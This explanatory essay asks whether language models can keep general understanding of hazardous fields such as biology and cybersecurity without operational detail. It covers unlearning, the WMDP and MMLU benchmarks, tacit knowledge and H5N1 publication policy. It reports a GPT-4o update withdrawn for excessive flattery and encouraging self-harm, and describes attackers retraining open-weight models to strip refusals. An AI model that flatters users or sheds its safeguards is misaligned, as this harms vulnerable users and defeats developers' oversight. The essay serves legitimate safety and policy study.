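# Separating knowledge about a hazardous topic from the operational knowledge it contains

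## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then write, translate and answer questions about most of the subjects the text covers, including some dangerous ones. Researchers in AI safety and policy have therefore asked whether a model can keep a general understanding of a hazardous field (what it is, why it matters and how governments control it) without the detail that would help someone act on it.

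People commonly know about a procedure without knowing how to carry it out. Most adults know that in a kidney transplant, surgeons place a healthy kidney from a living or dead donor into a patient whose own kidneys have failed. Many also know that the patient has to take drugs afterwards to keep the body from rejecting the organ, and that most countries forbid the sale of kidneys. That is enough to follow a news story, sign a donor card or argue about the law. To guide the operation, they would need to know far more, such as which vessels to join and in what order, how much of each drug to give, and what to do when the new kidney produces no urine.

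Topic knowledge, or awareness, means knowing what a field is, what it is for, its history, its risks and how it is governed. Operational knowledge means detail specific enough to help someone carry out a task, including the steps, quantities, choices along the way and how to fix failures. A person usually gets topic knowledge of transplants from newspapers and relatives, and operational knowledge from years in a hospital, whereas a language model gets both from the same training text.

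### Why developers ask

Developers gather training text from across the internet, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. A collection that size includes both patient leaflets about transplants and surgical textbooks on how to perform them. This mixture raises no concern for transplants, but it does in parts of biology, chemistry and computer security, where much of the material is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to benefit or to harm.

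A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen questions and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which nobody could have recalled.

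The difference is that gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone may download the file of numbers that makes it work. Whoever has the file can run the model without OpenAI's filters or monitoring, and can train it further. OpenAI acknowledged on release, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and post the altered copy for everybody else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

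Keeping the weights private would avoid the problem but lose the benefits of open weights, which let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, let outside researchers check a developer's claims, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model for themselves. A staged release is one compromise. The developer of GLM-5.3 first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer more time, but it still loses control of the model once the weights are published. The potential harm keeps growing, since open-weight models trail the best private ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

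A model that lacks the dangerous detail is therefore appealing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, describes the hope as a way to erase high-risk knowledge selectively while preserving useful capabilities. Deleting a whole subject would remove useful knowledge too. A model that knew nothing about transplants could not help a patient decide whether to join the waiting list, and one that knew nothing about epidemics would be little use to a health ministry.

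### How a language model holds what it has read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It repeatedly calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The calculation runs through a network of simple units called neurons, and the strength of each connection between neurons is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. Nobody types facts into them, and there is no entry for "kidney" that an engineer could find and delete.

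The neurons are arranged in layers, and the text passes through one layer after another. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. In the sentence "the surgeon lifted out the kidney and packed it in ice", attention lets the model connect "it" with "kidney". The feed-forward block then separately transforms the information collected at each position.

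OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 116.83 billion parameters, which here means the weights. The feed-forward blocks contain 114.71 billion of them and the attention blocks 0.96 billion; the rest turn tokens into numbers and back. The feed-forward share is so large because the model splits each feed-forward block into 128 alternative "experts" and uses only four of them for any one token. Models without experts divide their weights more evenly. The model's file is about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single high-end processor.

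Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses by far the most computation, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. For gpt-oss-120b, this took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of processor time. A model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage, according to the research that Casper and colleagues review. Pretraining scores predictions the same way for every kind of knowledge, whether the text comes from a surgical manual or a newspaper.

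Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images to make it useful to radiologists, or on sample conversations to teach it to be polite and to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pretraining does, so a developer can add a safeguard cheaply, but anyone else who has the weights can try to remove it at similarly low cost.

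### Three places to intervene

A developer who wants a model to understand a hazardous topic without having operational knowledge of it can act on the training data, the trained weights or the model's answers.

A developer can act on the data by leaving chosen documents out before pretraining begins, which researchers call data filtering. For transplants, the developer would drop the operating manuals and keep the patient leaflets, newspaper reports and organ-donation laws. Acting on the weights means changing the model after it has been trained on all the documents. Knowledge editing alters the model's answer about a chosen fact, and unlearning tries to make it stop showing a whole body of knowledge. Acting on the answer leaves the knowledge in the model and limits what reaches the user. The model may be trained to refuse or to speak only in general terms, or a separate program may block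 the reply.

Tse and colleagues order safeguards in much the same way, from the data through the trained model to its deployment, and argue that open release shifts the burden towards the earlier stages. Someone who downloads the weights need not run a separate filter. Trained refusal is part of the weights they download, but they can retrain those weights.

Researchers use two collections of text to specify what a model should unlearn. The forget set represents the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set represents the knowledge it should keep. For transplants, the forget set might contain surgical protocols and the retain set might contain general medicine. The result depends on how closely the chosen texts match the intended division between the two kinds of knowledge, and in practice the match varies.

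In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built their forget sets for computer security and biology differently. For computer security, they collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model grade each one. A passage qualified only if it had enough technical detail and clear enough instructions to act on, which excluded texts merely about the subject, such as general textbook passages. This rule nearly matches the distinction between operational and topic knowledge. For biology, they used the whole research papers from which they had drawn their test questions. A research paper explains why a problem matters as well as how the laboratory work was done, so the biology forget set contains both kinds of knowledge.

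The retain sets raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues assembled collections of general biology and general computing text, but trained with Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, because they feared that text too close to the forget set would reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, an unlearning paper from November 2026, still pairs the WMDP documents with Wikitext. Such a retain set protects general knowledge but gives no particular protection to an understanding of the hazardous field itself.

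### WMDP, the test of what should go

Most experiments on this question measure success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. Li and colleagues published it in 2024 together with an unlearning method. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI brought together the academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The writers worked out how a model might help an attacker in each field, then based questions on those scenarios. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

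Published counts of the questions differ. The launch page, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157. The number to use is 3,668, from the latest version of the paper, which has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The number fell because the team cut some questions in April 2024, after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out problems. According to the project's change log, in ecosyste.ms' copy of *The WMDP Benchmark*, some computer-security questions were too long and some biology questions had too little potential for misuse. The project's funding page on Manifund, a grant platform, had already listed as a main risk that contractors would write questions about general biology and chemistry instead of the specific knowledge that leads towards a hazard.

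The test is called a proxy because its questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge but not that knowledge itself. A public list of truly dangerous questions with the right answers marked would be a hazard. The questions instead cover precursors (things a person would have to learn first), neighbours (similar topics with lower risk) and components (single parts of a larger whole). A similar test on kidney transplants would leave out the operation. It might ask how trainees practise joining small vessels (a precursor), about liver transplants (a neighbour) or about the fluid that preserves a donated kidney (a component). Experts flagged and removed whatever looked sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against American export controls.

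Li and colleagues could check whether their public questions were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge because they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one model, and the same team wrote both sets in the same format.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Researchers who remove knowledge from a model hope to bring its score down to about that level. An unmodified GPT-4 scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in computer security. But a model can score well above 25% without knowing any biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made a stricter set of 868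 questions by removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the options together, and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, Li and colleagues reason, but a model that scores well may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence. WMDP therefore tests factual knowledge and does not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the resources they already have.

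It also does not separate topic knowledge from operational knowledge. The biology part includes questions on the history of biological weapons, and 271 of the computer-security questions and 127 of the chemistry questions fall under headings such as "background knowledge" and "general knowledge". A fall in the total score could come from the loss of either kind of knowledge.

### MMLU, the test of what should stay

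A model that had forgotten everything would also score 25% on WMDP, so researchers report a second score, usually on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test to measure how much models learn in pretraining. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine, which students collected from practice exams and other free online sources. Online workers without special training answered 34.5% correctly, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%. Gpt-oss-120b scores 90.0%.

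The average covers 57 subjects, so a model could lose all its knowledge of one and its score would barely change. Studies of unlearning therefore also look at the subjects closest to the hazard: college biology and virology for biology, and college computer science and computer security for cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues report two separate scores, one for the 53 subjects outside biology and one for high-school and college biology. They leave virology out of the second score because it overlaps too much with WMDP.

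Another reason to be wary of the virology questions is that many of them contain errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions by hand. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, most often a wrong answer marked as right. Strong models scored around 60% on all the virology questions and around 90% on the sound ones. This makes virology, the MMLU subject closest to WMDP's biology, the subject whose scores are hardest to trust.

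## Facts, instructions and skill: what "operational" means

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and psychologists similarly distinguish facts people can state from skills they show in performance. But people can write down much of what helps with a task as plain statements of fact, so operational knowledge includes facts as well as skills. Separating it from topic knowledge therefore requires a different distinction.

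### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may not see how to apply it.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose that to use a maxim well, a player had to know a further truth about how to use it. He would then need another truth to use that one well, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist of knowing truths, however many. People show that they know how to do something by doing it well, as a good cook does by cooking good food.

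Ryle thought that even knowing a fact takes some know-how. Someone might be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but not use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village in between. Ryle called merely being able to recite a fact "museum-possession" of knowledge, and being able to use it "workshop-possession". The two are hard to distinguish with a multiple-choice test such as WMDP.

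Most philosophers long accepted Ryle's view. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the question in 2001 by arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that (Navarro, *Knowing how to*, 2021). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their reasoning, which starts from grammar. Knowing where the piano is requires knowing a true answer to the question "where is it?", and "knows how" seems to work the same way. On this view, Mary knows how to swim if there is a way of swimming that she knows she could use herself. Defenders answer the regress by denying that people must consult a fact before they use it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the door handle without first thinking about door handles.

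The obvious objection is that a person can know such a fact and still be unable to swim. If an instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that she could swim that way too, the beginner may believe it and still drown in deep water. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view reply that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong way, by watching, while a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this reply doesn't solve the problem, and other critics find the notion obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out, and someone who represents a task practically breaks it down into things she can already do.

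Pavese's comparison is useful for work on AI safety whichever side of the dispute is right. In another case from the same debate, Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light fittings, reads accurate instructions for changing a bulb in a book that is otherwise full of errors. Philosophers disagree about whether he then knows how to change it, because he was lucky to open the book at a sound page. The instructions help him either way, because he can already do each step, whereas the beginner at the pool can't yet do any part of what the instructor points at. A transplant surgeon can follow "join the donor vein to the recipient's vein" as a single step, but almost anyone else would need years to learn the skill it names.

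### Facts that turn into skill

Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which people can state, from procedural knowledge, which they show in performance. Some of the best-known evidence for the distinction comes from a patient called HM. Surgeons removed parts of his brain, including the hippocampus, to relieve severe epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. The separation was not complete, because at the start of each trial someone had to tell him what the task was before he could do it.

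In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, the psychologist John Anderson (1981) gave an account of how people get from one kind of knowledge to the other. A learner first stores instructions as facts and uses general problem-solving methods to act on them. This is slow because the learner has to keep recalling the facts and holding them in mind. When one of Anderson's geometry students first met a rule about congruent triangles in an exercise, the student reread its wording aloud and checked each phrase against the diagram, with long pauses.

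With practice, the learner turns the facts into if-then rules, a process Anderson called compilation. One of his simplest rules is that if the goal is to give the plural of "man", then say "men". Compilation merges small steps into a larger one and builds the relevant facts into the rule, so the learner no longer has to look them up. Anderson estimated that reasonable proficiency in any significant mental skill takes a hundred hours or more. He also saw an advantage in starting with facts, because disregarding a fact that turns out to be wrong is much easier than correcting a faulty habit.

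Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was interested in what instructions leave out. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes tacit knowledge as things people know but cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance even if she can't explain how, or believes a wrong explanation. A teacher can give instructions, but the pupil has to discover for himself whatever the words don't convey. Much of Polanyi's evidence comes from medicine. Students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. This is why he valued apprenticeship. In a passage reproduced in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he argues that an apprentice who watches a master can pick up rules that the master doesn't know he follows.

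Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and that this may help in training. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate acts still has to find the knack of combining them.

### Why none of these distinctions is enough

The philosophers' and psychologists' distinctions between facts and skill can fail to identify operational knowledge when applied to dangerous topics. A transplant unit's written protocol, for example, lists steps, drugs, doses and times. Anyone can read it aloud, so it is declarative, and on Anderson's account a trainee who reads it has acquired facts but no skill yet. The protocol is still operational, because it helps someone carry out the task.

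An author can write the steps of a protocol as commands or as statements. Ryle pointed out that recipes come naturally as commands, which nobody can affirm or deny, so he might have objected that a protocol does not consist of statements at all. But an author can easily change "Join the vein before the artery" to "surgeons usually join the vein before the artery", and the reader learns the same thing. A developer who removed every command from a model's training text and left the statements would therefore remove very little operational knowledge.

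Ryle also thought that written rules matter mainly to people who are still learning. He wrote that they belong in "manuals for novices" because an expert no longer needs them, and he therefore thought less of rules as an account of skill. The same observation gives developers worried about misuse a reason to take written rules more seriously, because written detail helps novices and half-trained people most.

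It also does not matter whether the model has the skill itself. A language model cannot hold a scalpel, but it could still tell a surgeon which clamp to release next. The psychologists' distinction is about how a mind holds its knowledge. Whether language models also hold facts and procedures separately affects how a developer might remove one of them, but not how much an answer helps the person reading it.

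The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge also fails to separate operational knowledge from the rest. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* follows the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in defining explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". That covers both the patient leaflet and the surgical protocol. Tacit knowledge, in the strict sense of what nobody has put into words, is mostly missing from a model's training text, so a developer has little of it to remove.

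The remaining option is to define operational detail by its use, regardless of its grammar or how the model stores it. The drawback is that whether a detail counts as operational then depends on who is reading and what they can already do.

An experiment by Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) shows how awkward it is to separate facts from procedure, even in written reasoning. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, this team, which is not the one that built WMDP, tested 32 language models on 13 sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense and academic subjects. They had GPT-4 split the reasoning behind each answer into the facts it used and a general plan for reaching it. They then gave the models each question with the facts, with the plan, with both or with neither. Their score is the proportion by which a hint reduces a model's error rate. Most of the published figures are above 1, so they must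 be multiples of that proportion.

Facts helped more than plans on ten of the 13 question sets in the paper's table, one of them by a very small margin, though the paper's text gives the count as nine. On the hardest mathematics in the study, facts scored 4.52 and plans 1.33. Plans did better on simple arithmetic problems, by 5.14 to 2.15 on one set, and on one set of common-sense questions. Using both together worked better than using either alone on 12 of the 13 sets. The models included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

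The team defined procedural knowledge as a general strategy with no specific details. For transplants, the dose of a drug would be a fact, and "prepare the vessels, then join them" would be a procedure. Operational knowledge needs both, and the dose is probably harder to guess. The team also found that the order of a list of facts can alone reveal the procedure, so they shuffled the facts and mixed in irrelevant ones.

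*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests a related ability, reconstructing an expert's procedure from memory. It covers four models and the decision rules of well-known investors. The first step in Warren Buffett's checklist, for instance, is whether he understands the business, and if he doesn't, the analysis stops there. On questions about procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an overall automatic score of 0.93 out of 1. When Chen and Qu checked each decision point separately, the leading models scored only about 0.77, and about 0.6 when they had to apply the rules to a new case. Chen and Qu describe the comparison as preliminary, and the scoring was not uniform across models. The results suggest that a fluent answer can leave out steps, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has operational knowledge has to check the steps one at a time.

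### Four levels of knowledge

Because operational detail shades into general understanding, it helps to divide knowledge of a field into levels.

| Level | What someone knows | Kidney transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the field exists and what people use it for | Surgeons can replace a failed kidney with a donated one |
| Mechanism | How and why it works | The new kidney needs a blood supply and a drain for urine, and the immune system attacks it unless drugs hold the attack back |
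| Steps | What to do, in what order and in what quantity | Which vessels to join first, which drugs to give, how much and when |
| Judgement | How to adapt, and what to do when something fails | Why a new kidney has stopped producing urine, and what to try first |

Broadly, knowing that a procedure exists and how it works is topic knowledge, while knowing the steps and having the judgement to carry them out is operational. The history, ethics and law of transplants are not a separate category here, but they also count as topic knowledge, since knowing that most countries forbid the sale of kidneys, for example, doesn't help anyone perform a transplant.

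In these terms, WMDP's forget set for computer security consists mostly of steps, while the one for biology mixes steps with mechanism.

Even facts about existence can be dangerous, so the table is not a scale of danger. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can lead to harm. A data hazard is specific information that creates a risk if it spreads, such as the blueprint for a weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb was an idea hazard because physicists who had it could start working out the rest.

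Transplant surgery provides a benign example. In December 1954, surgeons in Boston successfully transplanted a kidney from one identical twin to the other. The news contained no surgical detail, but surgeons elsewhere learned from it that the operation was possible and, since identical twins do not reject each other's tissue, that rejection was the main problem left to solve. Transplant researchers could plan their careers around this information, which was of no practical use to an ordinary newspaper reader.

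Idea hazards mostly come from ideas that are new or little known. A developer gains almost nothing by hiding from a model that biological weapons exist, since every adult knows it. A data hazard can be as short as an idea hazard, because a single number may be all that someone is missing. A dose therefore counts as operational, as the steps of a procedure do, even when it appears alone and looks like trivia.

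### Three hard cases

The boundary between mechanism and steps is the least secure in the table, because some explanations of a mechanism imply the step. For example, a school biology lesson could explain that a donated kidney deteriorates while it has no blood supply, and that cold slows the deterioration. Anyone who understands this can infer that the surgical team should chill the kidney and hurry. They can't infer the temperature, the composition of the preserving fluid or how many hours the team has. The explanation shows what kind of step to take but not the details, so the distinction mostly holds. It holds less well for expert readers, since a physiologist could infer more than a schoolchild and would know which experiments could supply the rest.

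Other facts help mainly by directing attention. Suppose a senior surgeon tells a trainee which of twenty published techniques is worth reading about. The remark contains no step and explains nothing, so it belongs at the level of existence, yet it may save the trainee months. Bostrom called the dangerous version an attention hazard. Pointing to an idea or data can raise the risk even when it is already public, because it shortens somebody's search. The four levels handle this case badly because they classify information by how detailed it is, and a pointer is valuable because of what it lets the reader ignore. A developer who kept only information about existence and mechanism could still leave such pointers in.

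Troubleshooting advice poses a different problem because it looks minor. For example, if a transplanted kidney suddenly stops producing urine, staff should check the catheter for a blockage before they suspect the kidney. This short rule has the same if-then form as Anderson's rules, and an experienced nurse might think it too obvious to write down. But it may help someone who is stuck more than the whole protocol would. Such advice belongs at the level of judgement and is operational, however general it sounds.

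Text can never convey all of that level. Polanyi's example was percussion, in which a doctor taps on a patient's body and judges what lies underneath by sound and touch. A written answer can't supply the trained touch and hearing this takes. But a model that answers questions can supply more of the judgement than a book can. Ryle's poor chess player knew all the maxims and failed partly because the right one didn't occur to him at the right moment. A person who describes his problem to a model can be given the right maxim instead of having to think of it himself, though he may still fail to apply it.

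### Skill as a barrier in nuclear weapons

If enough of a dangerous task is tacit, people who have only the written steps will struggle, and it matters less what a model can write. The best-known argument of this kind is about nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of how the weapons were developed and spread, and on what designers remembered of their work. They concluded that tacit knowledge, which people carry and documents don't, was crucial to it. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than to copying. The two put the case to newspaper readers on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, under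 the headline *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

An earlier American experiment points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California recruited three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources alone. With their scientific training and an understanding of the mechanism, they worked out a design on paper themselves. But they did not have to produce the material or build the device, so the experiment reveals little about the practical skills needed to manufacture one.

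The historical evidence is also open to more than one reading. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper in the CIA's journal, Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is. He first lists what else a country would need, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. A lack of any of these could also explain why a weapons programme is slow. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in their own newspaper article that Britain, the Soviet Union, France, China and India had all mastered the bomb after the United States, so reinvention is evidently possible for a state willing to pay for it.

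The more modest version of the claim has held up better. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several losses that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the loss of materials, institutions and political meaning. Lacking tacit knowledge slows people down, but only trials with novices can measure how much it slows a novice who can consult a language model.

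The answer probably also differs between fields. Laboratory work in biology and chemistry involves handling materials, so a person with perfect instructions may still fail for lack of practice. In computer security, the written detail can be a finished program, which runs as well for a beginner as for the expert who wrote it.

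## How research oversight and the law separate general knowledge from usable detail

Governments and journal editors tried to separate general knowledge from usable detail in documents long before AI developers tried it in language models. This can be hard even in a document, which should be easier to edit than a model because a reviewer can read every sentence and remove the ones that seem dangerous. A panel of American experts tried to do this with two papers on bird flu in 2011, but reversed its advice about four months later.

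### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but health officials feared that it could evolve to spread more easily. In 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each reported laboratory work showing that the virus could become able to spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Before either journal published its paper, the US government asked an independent expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both manuscripts.

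The NSABB was asking for less operational knowledge and more topic knowledge in the H5N1 papers. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". It also wanted the authors to explain the aims and public health benefits of the work more fully and describe how they had protected laboratory staff and the public.

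The advice was not binding, but *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), a report from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, called the request unprecedented. In 2005, the board had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and advised open publication.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the two scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March, this time with a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members agreed unanimously that Kawaoka's revised paper should appear in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific revision.

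The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field had also persuaded them that knowing the particular mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information and become less willing to cooperate. They still advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would let someone construct a virus with both properties.

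The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They read his results as describing a virus that could spread between mammals and was apparently as harmful as the original strain. They accepted that the details might eventually help public health, but doubted that they would soon. Viruses in nature might evolve along other paths, so watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

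NIH accepted the majority's advice in April. Meanwhile, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised manuscript, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal does not prove that the original advice was wrong, since the manuscripts and the evidence had changed. The split vote is more informative, because all 18 members read the same text and asked the same question, whether it would enable misuse. They had little trouble finding the operational detail, but disagreed about what someone could do with it and how much good it would do. In its later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the NSABB acknowledged that such assessments are ultimately "informed but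 subjective judgments".

### Why the details could not go only to those who needed them

The journal editors agreed to consider cutting the methods from the papers only if flu researchers and surveillance teams could still get the full results by another route. The government accepted this condition and promised a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

Officials never had a system ready for sharing the withheld details with the people who needed them. When the board asked about progress in March, officials said they were still looking for one. The board called the need for such a system critical and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. For example, American export rules largely exempt research that anyone can read, but a methods section withheld from publication could lose the exemption. Its owner might then need a licence to send it to the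 people who most needed it, who were abroad in the countries where the virus was circulating.

The number of recipients was also a practical problem, because surveillance is only useful if many laboratories take part, and each laboratory that receives the details is another place from which they can leak. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that NIH was "kicking the can down the road" on the wider policy questions. An official replied that work on a sharing mechanism was continuing, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. The board's draft report on restricting communication, published in November 2012, did not cover the mechanism's design.

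In practice, the board had to choose between giving the methods to everyone and giving them to almost nobody. The developer of an open-weight model faces the same choice about its weights.

### The wording of American research policy

The board had written its main definition in 2007. Much of biology was dual-use, so the board defined a smaller category, dual-use research of concern. This is research that experts can reasonably expect to produce results that others could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. The board stressed that scientists should still carry out and publish most of this work, and that only a small part might need details removed, publication delayed or readership restricted.

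The important word is "directly", which concerns how much work a misuser would still have to do. The government's 2024 policy made this more explicit. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes the policy's definition, which covers results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". In transplant medicine, a finished drug schedule would meet such a definition, but a study of how the immune system recognises foreign tissue would not, because a doctor would need years of further work to get a treatment from it.

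In the November 2012 report, the board listed four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1:

- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines and other defences are lacking or weak.
- A misuser would need "little or no additional information" and only expertise and materials that are easy to obtain.

Only the last of these features is about the kind of information in the paper. The other three depend on the virus and the state of medicine, so the same paper could become safe to publish once a good vaccine existed. The board left open whether a paper must have all four features, and allowed that one could outweigh the rest.

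Rules about running experiments have changed more often than the definition. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to COGR, an association of research universities, it would have greatly increased the number of agents and types of experiment that needed review. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also led to the policy's replacement. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff interpreted the 2024 policy, describe it as quickly rescinded.

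The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced it and also supersedes the oversight policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the work could have serious consequences for society. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from an independent review body. Earlier policies relied on lists, while this one asks researchers and reviewers to judge the risk. A list is easy to apply but misses risks that no one foresaw when it was written. Judging each case can catch more, but reviewers may disagree, as the board did in 2012.

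The new policy does little to separate general knowledge from detail in finished papers. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The serious consequences the policy aims to prevent may include "an information hazard", but its list of definitions does not explain the term. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), mentions "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" as an aim and adds that the policy is not intended to impede publication.

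The policy mostly exempts work done purely on computers, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Most information therefore remains permitted. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy creates a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

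In late 2026, the new system was still being set up. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), work that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency has its own detailed requirements. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, though another passage gives departments until mid-January 2027 to issue their own. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

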